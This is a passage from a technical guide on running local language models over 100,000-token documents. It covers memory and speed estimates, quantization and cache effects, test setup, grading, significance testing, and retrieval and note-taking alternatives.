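By the same calculation, Qwen3.8-27B fits on a 24 GB card with a 100,000-token document, leaving only about 1,200 MiB free. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the Q4_K_M file as 17.1 GB, or 16,308 MiB. The document adds 6,250 MiB of cache, and the fixed state, buffers and driver add about 800 MiB if they resemble Bolt's, for a total of about 23,350 MiB. A full 128K window would need about 25,300 MiB, which is too much for the card, but an 8-bit cache would reduce that to about 21,450 MiB.

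### How long the model takes to read

Bolt processed the 4,096-token prompt at 1,605 tokens per second during prefill. At that speed, 100,000 tokens would take 62 seconds. The actual time is longer, because each new token attends to more earlier tokens than the one before it.

Measurements of another model give an idea of how much longer. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (December 2026) reports the speed of reading 512 tokens on the same type of card. It was 4,614 tokens per second with an empty context, 4,353 after 4,096 tokens and 4,125 after 8,192. Suppose the time per token rises in a straight line with the number of tokens before it. If $a$ is the time per token at the start and $c$ is the increase for each earlier token, reading $N$ tokens takes

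$$t = aN + \frac{cN^2}{2}$$

The speeds at the start and after 8,192 tokens give $a$ = 0.217 milliseconds and $c$ = 3.1 billionths of a second. The line then predicts 4,356 tokens per second after 4,096 tokens, almost exactly the measured speed. For 100,000 tokens, the first term is 22 seconds and the second is 16, for a total of about 37 seconds after rounding. This is a rough estimate, since 100,000 tokens is 12 times the longest context measured. But it shows that estimating from the speed on a short prompt can greatly understate the wait.

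The number of attention layers affects $c$, so Bolt may slow down less. It is worth timing one full-length document before running hundreds of questions.

### How fast it writes

Generating the answer is far slower per token. In Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, an RTX 3090 reads a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second with Qwen3.5-27B and writes at about 44. Because decode rereads the weights for every token, a simple rule gives its speed:

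$$\text{tokens per second} \approx \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

The RTX 3090 can read 936 GB per second from memory, so at 17.1 GB per token it could generate about 55 tokens per second. The measured speed is 44 because the card doesn't reach its full rated bandwidth.

A long document's cache adds to those bytes. If writing speed depends only on the number of bytes read, it should fall to $W/(W+C)$ of its speed without the cache, where $W$ is the size of the weights read per token and $C$ is the size of the cache. The Stack Sentinel's tests on a 12 GB RTX 4070 SUPER provide a check on this. The cache sizes in the table are estimates based on how much memory use grew between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens.

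| Model | File | Cache for 16,384 tokens | Predicted slowdown | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.7 GB | 0.3 GB | 4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.4 GB | 2.5 GB | 23% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.2 GB | 1.7 GB | 59% | 54.7% |

The predictions are within about five points. The smallest model slows down the most because its cache is larger than its weights. Gemma's cache barely grows because most of its attention layers only cover a short stretch of recent text. These layers don't count towards $A$ in the cache formula.

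Bartlett reports that Qwen3.8-27B runs at 42.1 tokens per second with a 16.7 GiB file. A 100,000-token document adds 6.1 GiB of cache, so the speed should fall to about 31 tokens per second.

#### Bolt with a full context

Bolt generated 91 tokens per second with 4,096 tokens in its cache and 82 with 102,400. The slowdown was small, probably because only eight layers read the whole cache for each new token. Using an 8-bit cache instead of a 16-bit one reduced the speed at 102,400 tokens by about a quarter, to 61 tokens per second. Both speeds at 102,400 tokens come from single runs, but a gap of 21 tokens per second is unlikely to be chance.

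The 8-bit cache had the opposite effect on the Stack Sentinel's smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, which wrote 41% faster with it at 32,768 tokens. A smaller cache means fewer bytes to read, but the software has to convert the stored numbers before using them. The saving probably outweighs the extra work when the cache is much larger than the weights, as it is in the 1.7B model. Bolt has little to gain, because its 16-bit cache is only 1 GiB. An 8-bit cache is worth using when the 16-bit one doesn't fit, as with Qwen3.8-27B on a 24 GB card, but it won't necessarily make the model faster.

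#### Guessing several tokens at once

Some models can generate text faster through multi-token prediction. A small extra part of the model predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions, so the output doesn't change. On Bartlett's card, this raised Qwen3.6-27B from 38 tokens per second to between 61 and 64, but it made Qwen 4 35B-A3B slightly slower. Multi-token prediction also takes up extra memory.

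Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* (September 2026) compared desktop graphics cards with three kinds of computer with unified memory. Some of these machines didn't have enough memory to use multi-token prediction with every program. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second, almost twice that of the RTX 3090, which would suggest about 80 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B with a short prompt. But Tom's Hardware concludes that software can severely limit performance even when the model fits in memory, so speeds estimated from bandwidth alone are best treated as what a well-matched program might achieve.

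### Room for reasoning

Reasoning tokens also take up cache and time. For demanding agent work with Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the response, which requires extending the window to a million tokens. Answering a question about a document should take far fewer. LongBench Pro allowed the newer models it tested 32,000 output tokens, slightly more than the 31,000 or so that a 128K window leaves after a 100,000-token document.

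Those 31,000 tokens need about 240 MiB of cache in Bolt and 1,940 MiB in Qwen3.8-27B. They also account for most of the waiting time. The table uses the speeds with about 100,000 tokens in the cache. The last column is for the 256 GB Apple computer in RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)*.

| Step | Bolt, RTX 3090 | Qwen3.8-27B, RTX 3090 (estimate) | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, M5 Ultra |
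|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 100,000 tokens | At least 62 seconds | At least 65 seconds | About 24 seconds |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 12 seconds | 32 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Writing 31,000 tokens | 6 minutes | 17 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 65 seconds for Qwen3.8-27B is an estimate based on the reading speed of Qwen3.5-27B, which has a similar architecture. If each answer used 10,000 tokens, the 100 questions of AA-LCR would take about 5 hours on the RTX 3090 with Bolt and 11 with Qwen3.8-27B.

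A model's context window can also be too short, even when the computer has plenty of memory. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, a much smaller model with a confusingly similar name, needs about 4 GB of memory but accepts only 64K tokens (NVIDIA, 2026). A 100,000-token report wouldn't fit in its context window on any computer.

### Computers with unified memory

Qwen3.8 Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. With six-bit weights and 128K tokens of context, its memory use on the M5 Ultra peaked at 156 GB, and it generated 96.5 tokens per second with multi-token prediction on.

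More people are likely to have a machine with 128 GB. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) describes Windows laptops from six manufacturers that use an NVIDIA chip and have up to 128 GB of unified memory. RigBase lists Flash-Next at 68.8 tokens per second on a 128 GB computer with AMD's Strix Halo chip, though that speed may not have been measured with a long document.

Strix Halo has a bandwidth of only about 256 GB per second, so dense models, which use every weight for every token, run slowly on it. The rule gives at most 15 tokens per second for the 17.1 GB file of Qwen3.8-27B, even with an empty context. Large mixture-of-experts models such as Flash-Next suit this kind of computer much better.

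### Moving part of a model off the card

Mixture-of-experts models can also run on a computer with a small graphics card, because the software can keep the experts in main memory and leave the attention layers and the cache on the card. InsiderLLM tried this with Qwen 4 35B-A3B, which came out on December 3, 2026. The four-bit download is 35.2 GB, including an 11.5 GB lookup table that works well from main memory or a fast disk.

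With only the table off the card, the model needed 22.3 GiB on the RTX 3090 and wrote 127 tokens per second. Moving all the experts to main memory as well reduced this to 3.5 GiB, but slowed writing to 42 tokens per second and reading to between 610 and 677. At that reading speed, a 100,000-token document would take at least two and a half minutes. On a 12 GB RTX 3060 with some of the experts in main memory, the model wrote 34 tokens per second. In a test with a smaller version of the model, putting the table on the card cut the speed to 2.25 tokens per second.

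A second graphics card is faster but costs more. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP* describes an eight-bit version that runs on two RTX 3090s with room for 266,537 tokens of 8-bit cache. RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* lists Qwen 4 35B-A3B with a 262K-token context window on the same hardware.

### What fits in 16, 24, 32 and 128 GB

The token counts in the table include reasoning and the answer. The calculated rows allow about 800 MiB for fixed state, buffers and the driver. They assume no other program is using much of the card's memory, but a browser or a second monitor can easily take several hundred MiB.

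| Memory | Model and file | Tokens that fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | Qwen3.5-9B, four-bit, about 5.5 GB | 131,072 if the cache takes up to 80 KiB per token | Calculated; the 27B model of the next generation needs only 64 KiB |
| 16 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, smaller four-bit file, 15.7 GB | About 10,000, or 19,000 with an 8-bit cache | Calculated |
| 16 GB | Qwen 4 35B-A3B, four-bit, experts in main memory | Probably 131,072 | InsiderLLM measured 3.5 GiB with short contexts |
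| 24 GB | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, two-bit | 131,072 | Bartlett's measurement |
| 24 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, four-bit, 17.1 GB | About 119,000, or 131,072 with an 8-bit cache | Calculated |
| 24 GB | Qwen 4 35B-A3B, four-bit, lookup table in main memory | At least 32,768 | InsiderLLM's measurement, with 1.5 GiB left |
| 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, four-bit, 17.1 GB | 131,072, with about 7 GiB left | Calculated |
| 32 GB | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, four-bit | 262,144 with an 8-bit cache | In daily use at a software company, according to McNulty and Copeland (2026), in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* |
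| 128 GB, unified | Qwen3.8-27B, unquantized, 54.7 GB | 262,144, the full window, but slowly | Calculated |
| 128 GB, unified | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, four-bit, 110 GB | Uncertain, with about 25 GiB left for the cache and the operating system | Calculated |

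## Running the test and deciding whether two models differ

Ollama, a popular program for running local models, defaults to a context window of about 4,000 tokens on graphics cards with less than 24 GiB of memory, according to Ollama's *Context length*. Someone who loads a 100,000-token report without changing this setting tests the model on about 4% of the text, and could mistake the low score for a weakness in the model. A fair comparison requires the right input and settings. Once those are in place, simple statistics show whether chance could explain the gap between two scores.

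### Getting the whole document to the model

The first step is to count the tokens with the model's own tokenizer, which comes with the download. If that tokenizer counts 8% more tokens than the one used for AA-LCR's published figures, an average legal set would take up about 125,800 of a 131,072-token window, leaving only about 5,200 for reasoning and the answer. The usual sign of too little space is an answer that breaks off or never starts.

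Converting PDFs to text can also cause errors. If the columns of a table run together, no model can answer a question about it, so it is worth reading a few converted pages. Both models should then receive the same text file.

The next step is to check that the software passes the whole input to the model. On graphics cards with 24 to 48 GiB of memory, Ollama's default window is about 32,000 tokens, or about a third of a 100,000-token report. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains that when a prompt is too long, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error and records this only in a detailed log that is off by default. If the documents are in earlier messages and the question is in the last one, the model may receive only the question.

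The blog post *Qwen-Code* (2026) reports that Ollama ignores the window size requested by programs that connect through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The post's solution is to save the size in the model's configuration, which Ollama calls a Modelfile.

Most local software reports how many input tokens it processed, which should match the tester's own count apart from a few tokens added to format the conversation. It is best to compare the counts on the first question about a document, because some programs later count only the tokens that weren't already in the KV cache. The tester can also insert made-up code words near the start, middle and end of the text and ask the model for all three. If the counts match but the answer omits a code word, the model is a more likely cause than the software.

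### Keeping the prompt the same

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on logic puzzles, using two consumer graphics cards. The program that generated the puzzles based their random names on the trial number, not the model, so every model received exactly the same prompts. With real documents, saving each complete prompt as a file has the same effect, because it fixes the instructions, the order of the documents and the wording of the question. If two models consistently answer in different formats, their prompts may not be identical.

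Each question needs a new chat. According to Qwen, Qwen3.8-27B keeps its reasoning from earlier messages in the context by default. A second question in the same chat would therefore come with thousands of extra tokens, and the earlier reasoning might contain part of the answer.

### Temperature and reasoning effort

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 0, the model always picks the most likely one. Artificial Analysis uses 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. Qwen recommends 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning and 0.7 without, and NVIDIA recommends 1.0 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Running each model at its developer's settings is reasonable, since most people will use it that way. A temperature of 0 makes repeated runs almost identical, which hides how often the answers would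 vary in normal use.

Reasoning effort can make a bigger difference. Qwen3.8-27B has low, medium and xhigh levels, and defaults to xhigh. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the default level, it wrote 22,276 reasoning tokens and took 21 minutes. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. Willison recommends starting with low effort or none.

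That advice needs testing on questions about long documents, because reasoning raised many models' scores on LongBench Pro, and Qwen3.8-27B's general score falls at lower settings. The user on Qwen's Hugging Face page who objected to the high default also pointed out that the model card omits the time and tokens behind its scores, which matter most to people with slow hardware. If the published scores come from the default setting, someone who turns it down shouldn't expect to match them.

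The effort setting may also have little effect on how much the model reasons. On the hosting company Doubleword's service, any level other than "none" turns reasoning on but doesn't set a different budget, according to its page on Qwen3.8-27B. In a discussion of Qwen's chat template, the file that formats prompts for the model, one user proposed a fix for a missing "medium" setting, and another reported that the effort setting only adds a sentence to the system prompt. If the model uses about as many reasoning tokens at low as at xhigh on a few questions, the setting probably doesn't work.

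Long reasoning can also fill the context window. With LM Studio's default window of 8,192 tokens, Willison's model ran out of room while reasoning about simple requests. On a 24 GB card, Qwen3.8-27B has room for about 119,000 tokens, so a 100,000-token report leaves about 19,000 for the reasoning and the answer. The pelican request used more than 25,000 tokens for its reasoning and drawing.

Islam and colleagues leave cut-off answers out of the accuracy calculation and report them separately, so that a lack of memory doesn't count as poor reasoning. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and is cut off on ten. Its accuracy is 67% on the questions it finished and 60% on all of them. The first figure helps with diagnosis, but the second is better for choosing a model because cut-off answers are useless.

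### What quantization costs

Published scores often come from a model's 16-bit version, while people at home usually run a smaller file. NVIDIA (2026) tested both versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The 16-bit version scored 52.00 on AA-LCR and the 4-bit version scored 49.19, a loss of 2.81 points. The 4-bit version did worse on nine of the 14 benchmarks NVIDIA lists and better on the other five.

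A score of 49.19% can't come from one run of 100 questions. It requires at least 16 runs, with 787 correct answers out of 1,600. If NVIDIA ran both versions 16 times, random variation between runs could explain a difference of up to 3.5 points at the 95% level, and less if the model usually gives the same answer to the same question. The loss is therefore probably real, but it might be much smaller or larger than 2.81 points.

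The result also doesn't isolate the effect of 4-bit weights, because only the experts have 4-bit weights in this version and the KV cache is 8-bit. NVIDIA tuned the quantization on samples of 32,000 tokens, about a third the length of AA-LCR's inputs. Other 4-bit files of the same model could lose more or less accuracy.

An older paper, *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025), tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with five quantization methods. Scores fell by less than one point on average with the two 8-bit methods, and by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points with the three 4-bit methods. Retrieval losses grew with input length and were up to five times larger in other languages than in English.

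The loss from quantization depended as much on the model as on the method. With BNB-nf4, the worst 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual retrieval test, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Retrieval tests such as RULER can also miss the damage. With an 8-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on NoCha, a test of claims about whole novels, but had no similar drop on RULER. These models date from 2024, and the study didn't cover the file formats that llama.cpp and Ollama normally use, so the figures are a reason to test a particular file but don't predict its score.

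#### A smaller KV cache

Damage from a compressed cache may appear only in long inputs. *WUSH-KV* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on RULER's needle tasks with a 2-bit cache:

| Input length (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 91.9% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 68.4% | 57.3% |

The results were close to those of a 16-bit cache at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and then got worse. Some of the decline would probably have happened with a 16-bit cache too. By contrast, every method tested in *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) found a single needle 100% of the time, but the inputs had at most 16,000 tokens. Damage to the cache can therefore go undetected in an easy test on a short input.

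The method used to compress the cache also affects accuracy. With the method in *D-Quant* (2026), which uses 2.26 bits per number, Qwen3-8B averaged 86.5 on RULER at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 87.3 with a 16-bit cache. In *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* by Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues (2026), a 1-bit cache lowered Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score from 84.2% to 47.8%, but a correction during decoding brought it back to 83.2%. *KVarN* (2026) reports that errors from a quantized cache build up over long outputs, so a model in reasoning mode may lose more accuracy than one that answers directly.

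The 8-bit cache recommended earlier for fitting Qwen3.8-27B on a 24 GB card uses far more bits than any of these caches, so it should do much less harm. Running the 20 longest questions with both an 8-bit and a 16-bit cache would reveal a large loss, but not a loss of a few points.

#### Longer reasoning

Quantization can make a model write more even when its answers stay correct. Lian, Krichene and colleagues measured this in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) on six tests with short inputs, mostly maths, programming and science. The table gives the range across quantization methods relative to the 16-bit version.

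| Model | Weights | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4-bit | −11.3 to +0.7 | +5% to +43% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3-bit | −26.8 to −5.4 | +25% to +292% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 4-bit | −0.7 to +2.5 | +4% to +43% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 3-bit | −10.4 to −0.1 | +19% to +60% |

The larger model kept its accuracy at four bits with every method, and its small gains are probably due to chance. Longer reasoning can cancel out the speed advantage of a smaller file. On one test, the 4-bit version of the 4B model took 292 seconds and the 16-bit version took 285. An output limit that is more than enough for the original model may also cut off the quantized version's output.

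Few people can run the 16-bit version at home to measure the loss, but a hosted 8-bit version is a good substitute if the documents aren't confidential. Doubleword charges $0.45 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-27B. A hundred questions, each with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, would cost $7.50.

### Asking each question in three ways

A wrong answer about a full document doesn't show why the model failed. Two checks from the procedure for rating questions serve as controls: asking the question without the document and asking it with only the evidence passages.

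| No document | Evidence only | Full document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Any result | Any result | The model remembered or guessed the answer, so the question needs replacing |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The reasoning is too hard, or the official answer is wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The surrounding text causes the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The selected passages leave out something the model needs |
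| Wrong | Right | Right | The model can find the evidence and use it |

Chance can produce any of these patterns on a single question, so the totals are more reliable. Suppose two models score as follows on 100 questions:

| Model | No document | Evidence only | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 82 | 66 |
| B | 3 | 78 | 75 |

Model B scores higher on full documents, although Model A scores slightly higher on the selected passages. Surrounding the evidence with the rest of the text lowers A's score by 16 points and B's by 3.

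The evidence-only control can go wrong in two ways. If the passages lack their table headings, dates or units, the model may fail for that reason alone. The control also removes similar passages, such as last year's figures, so a lower score on the full document may come from confusion between passages as well as from length.

### Grading the answers

AA-LCR's grading model only checks whether each answer agrees with the official one (equality checking) and gives no explanation. The stricter prompt for Humanity's Last Exam has the grader extract the final answer, allow a small margin for numbers, avoid solving the problem itself and explain its decision. The explanations make it easier for a person to find mistakes.

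Common grading problems include answers in different units, answers that give two figures, and correct figures with a false explanation. A script can grade some of the easy answers. In AA-AnalystAgent, another Artificial Analysis test, a numerical check passes answers that have the right value, unit and precision. It never marks an answer wrong, so all the rest go to the grading model.

Grading errors change both the scores and the gap between them. If $a$ is the true accuracy, $m$ is the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, the measured score is

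$$s = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

With $m$ = 3% and $f$ = 5%, true accuracies of 66% for model A and 75% for model B become measured scores of 65.7% and 74.0%, so the gap shrinks slightly, from 9 points to 8.3. But if model A writes more convincing wrong answers and the grader accepts 15% of them, A's score rises to 69.1% and the gap falls to 4.9 points.

A person should therefore check some of the grades without knowing which model wrote the answers. The most important ones are for questions that only one model got right, because they decide the comparison. A random sample of the others is also useful, but if a person checks 30 grades and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be almost 10%. More graders help only if they apply the instructions in the same way, which MLCR's three judges did not do at first.

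A hosted grader receives the questions and answers even if the documents stay on the local machine. For confidential work, a local model or a person has to do the grading.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

A test uses only a sample of the questions that someone might ask. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the approximate 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If model A scores 66% and model B scores 75% on 100 questions, the 95% margins of error are 9.3 and 8.5 points. The margin for the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of the squares of their margins, or 12.6 points here. The 9-point difference could therefore reflect anything from a 4-point lead for A to a 22-point lead for B, so the two published scores don't show which model is better.

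The formula doesn't work well for small samples or scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero. Islam and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

#### Comparing answers to the same questions

Someone who has both models' answers can do better by comparing them question by question. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't favour either model. Suppose the 100 questions divide like this:

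| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 6 |
| A wrong | 15 | 19 |

The models differ on 21 questions, of which B wins 15 and A wins 6. If they were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{21}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{21} = 0.078$$

This is called an exact McNemar test. Equally good models would produce such a split about 8% of the time, which is some evidence for B but falls short of the usual 5% threshold. The same 9-point gap can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how often the models disagree:

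| Questions only B got right | Questions only A got right | p |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.26 |

More questions also help. If the same pattern held for 200 questions, with a split of 30 to 12, p would be 0.008.

#### Questions that share documents

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same documents aren't. With $g$ questions per document set and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, the margin grows by a factor of about

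$$\sqrt{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

With four questions per set and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the margin for a score of 66% rises from 9.3 to 11.7 points.

The question-by-question comparison needs a similar correction. Suppose all 21 differences come from six document sets:

| Document set | Only B right | Only A right | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
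| 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | +9 |

If the models were equally good, each set's lead would be as likely to go to A as to B. The five sets with a lead therefore allow 32 equally likely combinations. B leads by at least 9 overall in three of them, and A does in three others, so p is 6/32, or 0.19. With more sets, a short program can try several thousand random combinations instead. The evidence for B is much weaker than it seemed because most of the lead comes from three sets. New questions about new documents therefore add more information than further questions about the same reports.

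#### Repeated runs

Running the same questions again reduces the uncertainty from random variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always gets 54 questions right, always gets 22 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 24. Its average score is 66%. The margin of error is 9.3 points with one run, 8.4 with three, and 7.9 with an unlimited number. Treating three runs as 300 separate questions would give a misleadingly small margin of 5.4 points.

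Three runs are still useful for seeing how consistent a model is. On average, this model would get 57 questions right in all three runs and 75 right at least once. The first number matters to someone who asks each question once and relies on the answer. Artificial Analysis uses a similar measure for AA-AnalystAgent, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly all five times. To compare two models after several runs, a tester can average each model's results for each question and add up the differences within each document set.

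Three runs of AA-LCR with Qwen3.8-27B would take about 33 hours on an RTX 3090, assuming 10,000 output tokens per answer.

#### Making the choice

A result that is not significant at the 5% level can still be good enough for a decision. If B scores higher than A, runs as fast, and fits on the same card, choosing B makes sense at p = 0.08 or even 0.19, because A has no offsetting advantage. If B requires a new graphics card, it would be better to test more documents first.

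Testing many models increases the risk that one looks better than the others by chance. Ten independent comparisons between equally good models have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Testing the best two again on new questions reduces this risk.

### Checklist

1. Convert the documents to text once, check some of the tables, and count the tokens with each model's tokenizer.
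2. Set the context window explicitly, with room for the reasoning and answer. Compare the software's input count with your own and ask for the three code words.
3. Save each complete prompt, use the same file for both models, and start a new chat for every question.
4. Record the exact model file, cache precision, software version, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit.
5. Try about 20 questions at two effort levels. Compare the accuracy, time and number of reasoning tokens.
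6. Ask every question without the document and with only the evidence, then replace any that the model can answer from memory.
7. Run the full documents. Count cut-off answers as wrong in the main score, but also list them separately.
8. Use the same grader and instructions for both models. Check by hand every question that only one model got right, plus a sample of the rest.
9. Compare the models question by question, then by document set. Report the number of wins on each side along with the scores.
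10. If the result is unclear and the choice is expensive, add questions about new documents before repeating the old ones.

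## What to do when a local model falls short

A local model that gets long-document questions wrong may do better if it reads less text at a time or has had more suitable training. If the model passes the evidence-only control, changing what it reads may be enough. If it fails, it needs help with the calculation, or the question needs a stronger model.

Suppose someone has ten short annual reports of 10,000 tokens each and asks how many of the companies took in more cash from financing than from operations in 2025. The model has to find two figures in each report, compare them, and count the companies that qualify. Putting all the reports in one prompt takes 100,000 tokens. The correct answer is four, but if the model mistakenly takes one figure from the 2024 column, it could answer five.

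The easiest thing to try is a different prompt. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asking for the supporting line numbers along with the answer raised Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's accuracy on long inputs by 3 to 12 points, though it didn't help gpt-oss-120b. Line numbers also make the answer easier for a person to check.

### Retrieving passages

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives the model only the passages that seem related to the question. Software cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens, and a small embedding model turns each chunk $c$ and the question $q$ into vectors. The software then ranks the chunks by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's:

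$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

The language model receives only the few highest-ranked chunks. With ten chunks of 256 tokens, it processes 2,560 tokens instead of 100,000, so the answer starts within seconds and the KV cache uses little memory.

The software ranks each chunk separately, so the top ten may not contain every fact needed to answer the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measured this on questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten chunks included at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. Retrieving more chunks helps, but it gives the model more to read. In texts of a million characters, finding both facts for two-step questions required retrieving more than 200,000 characters, a fifth of the text.

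Direct reading also gave better answers. Three open-weight models, including Lightning, scored 13 to 36 points higher on the news questions when they read long inputs than when they used retrieval. That comparison was biased towards direct reading, because the long inputs always contained the right articles, while the retrieval software had to search all 609 articles. In a fairer test, both methods used the same 11 research papers, and direct reading still scored 0.07 to 0.24 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

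Retrieval works worst for questions that involve counting or comparing. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the example "Who is the youngest candidate?", which requires every CV in the collection, while retrieval returns a fixed number of chunks. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested such questions on more than 2,000 CVs. The best existing method scored 1.51 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the official answer. Their own system retrieves whole documents, filters out irrelevant ones and uses ordinary programs to count and sort. It scored 6.63 with Qwen2.5-14B, still far too low to be useful.

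For the ten reports, a simple improvement is to search each one separately. Taking ten chunks from each report gives 25,600 tokens in total and includes every company. This works only because the user knows in advance that every report matters.

The model can also search repeatedly, choosing new search terms after each result. In *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about novels, repeated searching did better than a single search for nearly all models, but models that could handle the whole novel did better still when given all of it. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) also describes direct reading as more accurate and retrieval as less costly, but notes that recent studies contradict each other. Retrieval makes most sense for looking up facts in a collection too large for the model to read.

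### Reading in parts and combining notes

A memory agent reads all the text, but only one part at a time. *InfoMem* (2026) describes the process as a repeated update. If $x$ is the question, $c_t$ is the next part of the text and $M_{t-1}$ is the notes so far, the model $\pi$ writes new notes

$$M_t = \pi(M_{t-1}, c_t, x)$$

After the last part, it answers from the question and the final notes alone. Anything missing from those notes is lost.

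*MemReread* (2026) points out that a model that takes notes as it reads may delete a fact before later text shows that it matters, and proposes rereading as a remedy. Theologitis and colleagues give an example from *Dracula*, split into its 46 letters, diaries and other documents. A memory agent had to list Dracula's victims. It read about a ship's crew disappearing before it reached the evidence that Dracula was aboard, and the deaths gradually dropped out of its notes.

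For the ten reports, separate notes avoid this problem. The user starts a new chat for each report, asks for the same two figures, and combines the results in a spreadsheet or a final prompt. The table assumes running notes of 1,000 tokens or separate notes of 100 tokens per report. The wrong answers are invented.

| Method | Tokens read | Likely error | Answer (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 100,000 | One figure comes from the 2024 column | 5 |
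| Retrieval, ten chunks in total | 2,560 | Four companies have no cash-flow figures in the chunks | 2 |
| Retrieval, ten chunks per report | 25,600 | A chunk lacks the heading that shows the year | 3 |
| Running notes | 110,000 | An early company drops out of the notes | 3 |
| Separate notes | 101,000 | The model copies a subtotal instead of total financing cash | 5 |

Taking notes on each section separately uses about as many tokens as reading the whole document at once, but much less computation. Ten inputs of 10,000 tokens require a tenth of the query-key comparisons of one input of 100,000. The cache for each input is also a tenth of the size, about 625 MiB instead of 6,250 MiB for Qwen3.8-27B, which can let the model fit on a smaller card.

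Even at 97% accuracy per company, the model would get all ten right only 74% of the time if errors are independent. Asking for the figures is therefore better than asking for the count, because a person can check twenty figures in a few minutes.

Ten full-length reports at LEDGER's average of 126,000 tokens would total 1.26 million tokens, too many to read directly even with Qwen3.8-27B's window extended to a million. Taking notes on each report separately would still work, but in a 131,072-token window an average report would leave only about 5,000 tokens for reasoning and notes.

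#### CorpusQA: direct reading, notes and retrieval compared

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on questions much like the one about the ten reports. The benchmark has 1,316 questions about company filings, universities and real estate, in four sets of 329. The average input length ranges from 92,500 tokens in the shortest set to 7.8 million in the longest. The questions range from easy ones, such as which five universities have the highest enrolment, to hard ones, such as which universities with admission rates below 50% have graduation rates more than 15 points above that group's average.

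To get reliable answers, the researchers first turned the documents into a table. For some of the material, three language models extracted each value several times, and a value was kept only if a clear majority of the results matched. A language model then translated each question into a database query, and a program ran the query on the table. The tested models see only the original documents. People checked 2,000 of the extracted records and initially disagreed with a few percent, but a second review found the extraction correct in every disputed case. The translation into queries could still introduce errors.

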